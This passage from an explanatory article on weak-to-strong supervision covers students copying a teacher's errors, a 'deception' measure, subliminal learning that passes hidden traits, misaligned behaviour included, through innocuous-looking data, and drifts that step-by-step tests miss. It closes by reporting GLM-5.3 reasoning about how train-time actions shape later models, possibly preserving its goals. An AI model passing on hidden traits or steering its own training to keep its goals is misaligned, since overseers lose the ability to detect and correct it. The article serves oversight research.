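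"Deception" is probably too strong a word for it. In one example, a user asks how to steal electricity. The teacher gave the harmless response a 43% chance of being the better one, and the strong model trained on ground truth gave it 99%. The student trained on weak labels gave it 53% without the second goal and 30% with it. This counts as deception under the formula, but it looks more like the second goal changed an answer that was already uncertain. A teacher's labels are least informative where its probabilities are near 50%, so students probably learn those answers less firmly, and a competing goal would overturn them first.

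Yang and colleagues tested a related explanation by keeping only the labels that were correct and confident. The deception score didn't fall, so wrong labels can't be the only cause. But this filter leaves the student with no examples from the teacher's blind spot, and the student's answers there could still be the easiest to overturn. The result is worrying for an overseer under either explanation, because the mistakes would be equally hard to find.

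### Two ways the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. First, a large language model has learned from huge amounts of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. Today's strong models have had much less training data from which to learn a smaller model's mistakes.

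To see how much this could matter, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student could repeat it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, average PGR fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

If models can copy people's errors this easily, adding steps wouldn't help, because when every student copies perfectly, the last one is only as accurate as the first teacher. Smaller steps don't make human errors less predictable, and every model in the chain would presumably have read enough human writing to recognize them. Such a chain might preserve the overseer's judgments faithfully, but its last model would also approve whatever would have fooled the overseer.

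The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that today's models have already seen human-level answers in their training text. This should help most in the early steps of a chain, where the problems are close to what people write about. Those are also the steps that people can test, so good results there could make the later steps look safer than they are.

In one experiment that avoids this problem, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to label photographs for two stronger models that had learned from images without labels.

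| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | With ground-truth labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

So weak labels can elicit knowledge that a model has never seen stated, at least over a single step of supervision. However, the students had limited capacity to copy AlexNet's errors because only a simple classifier on top of each model was trainable.

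### Traits that pass on unnoticed

A student can also inherit things that its teacher's labels don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
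2. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. A student trains on the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the data can also be computer code or written reasoning, and that the trait can be misaligned behaviour. A filter that checks whether each answer is correct wouldn't stop the trait from being passed on, because the answers can be correct. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that in many cases a human reader or a language model acting as judge finds little or no trace of the trait in the data.

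Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that sharing a base model makes a great difference but isn't strictly necessary. They trained many students on numbers from animal-loving teachers and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unmodified models. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and how much those students' preference typically rose.

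| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

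This seems to protect chains that climb to larger models, since models of different sizes can't share starting weights. But the protection was much weaker in on-policy distillation, where the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed it to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion, the same direction as weak-to-strong training, but picked up little from any of them.

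It is still unclear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of a small set of added ones. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after a full update, but in a much smaller model that had not learned to follow instructions. They tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

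Subliminal learning could in principle pass on good traits too, as the induction requires. But a developer who can't see traits in the data can't easily tell which ones a student will pick up.

### Can people check every link?

Keeping each step small may reduce these problems. A student only slightly stronger than its teacher should be easier to examine, and people can stop the chain as soon as a model fails a test. The deception scores were lower when the gap was smaller, which fits this view. Burns and colleagues also found that in reward modelling, students usually kept improving throughout training when the gap was small. When it was large, they often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors.

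Some tests don't require knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues suggest eliciting several related judgments and checking that they agree. For example, a model that calls a program safe to run shouldn't also report that the program has a serious security flaw. Contradictions would be a useful warning, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

Testing each model only against the one before it can miss a slow drift. Suppose a test can only detect falls of 5 percentage points or more in how often a model does what its overseers want, and each student is 2 points worse than its teacher. Every student passes, but after ten steps the last model is 20 points worse than the first. Comparing every model with the first one would catch this, but only on questions that people can still judge. On harder questions, an earlier model in the chain has to do the judging, so the test is only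 as reliable as that model.

Detecting an inherited trait can also depend on the prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training, so a tester who left them out could easily have missed the trait.

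Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model takes its own future training into account. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve misaligned goals.
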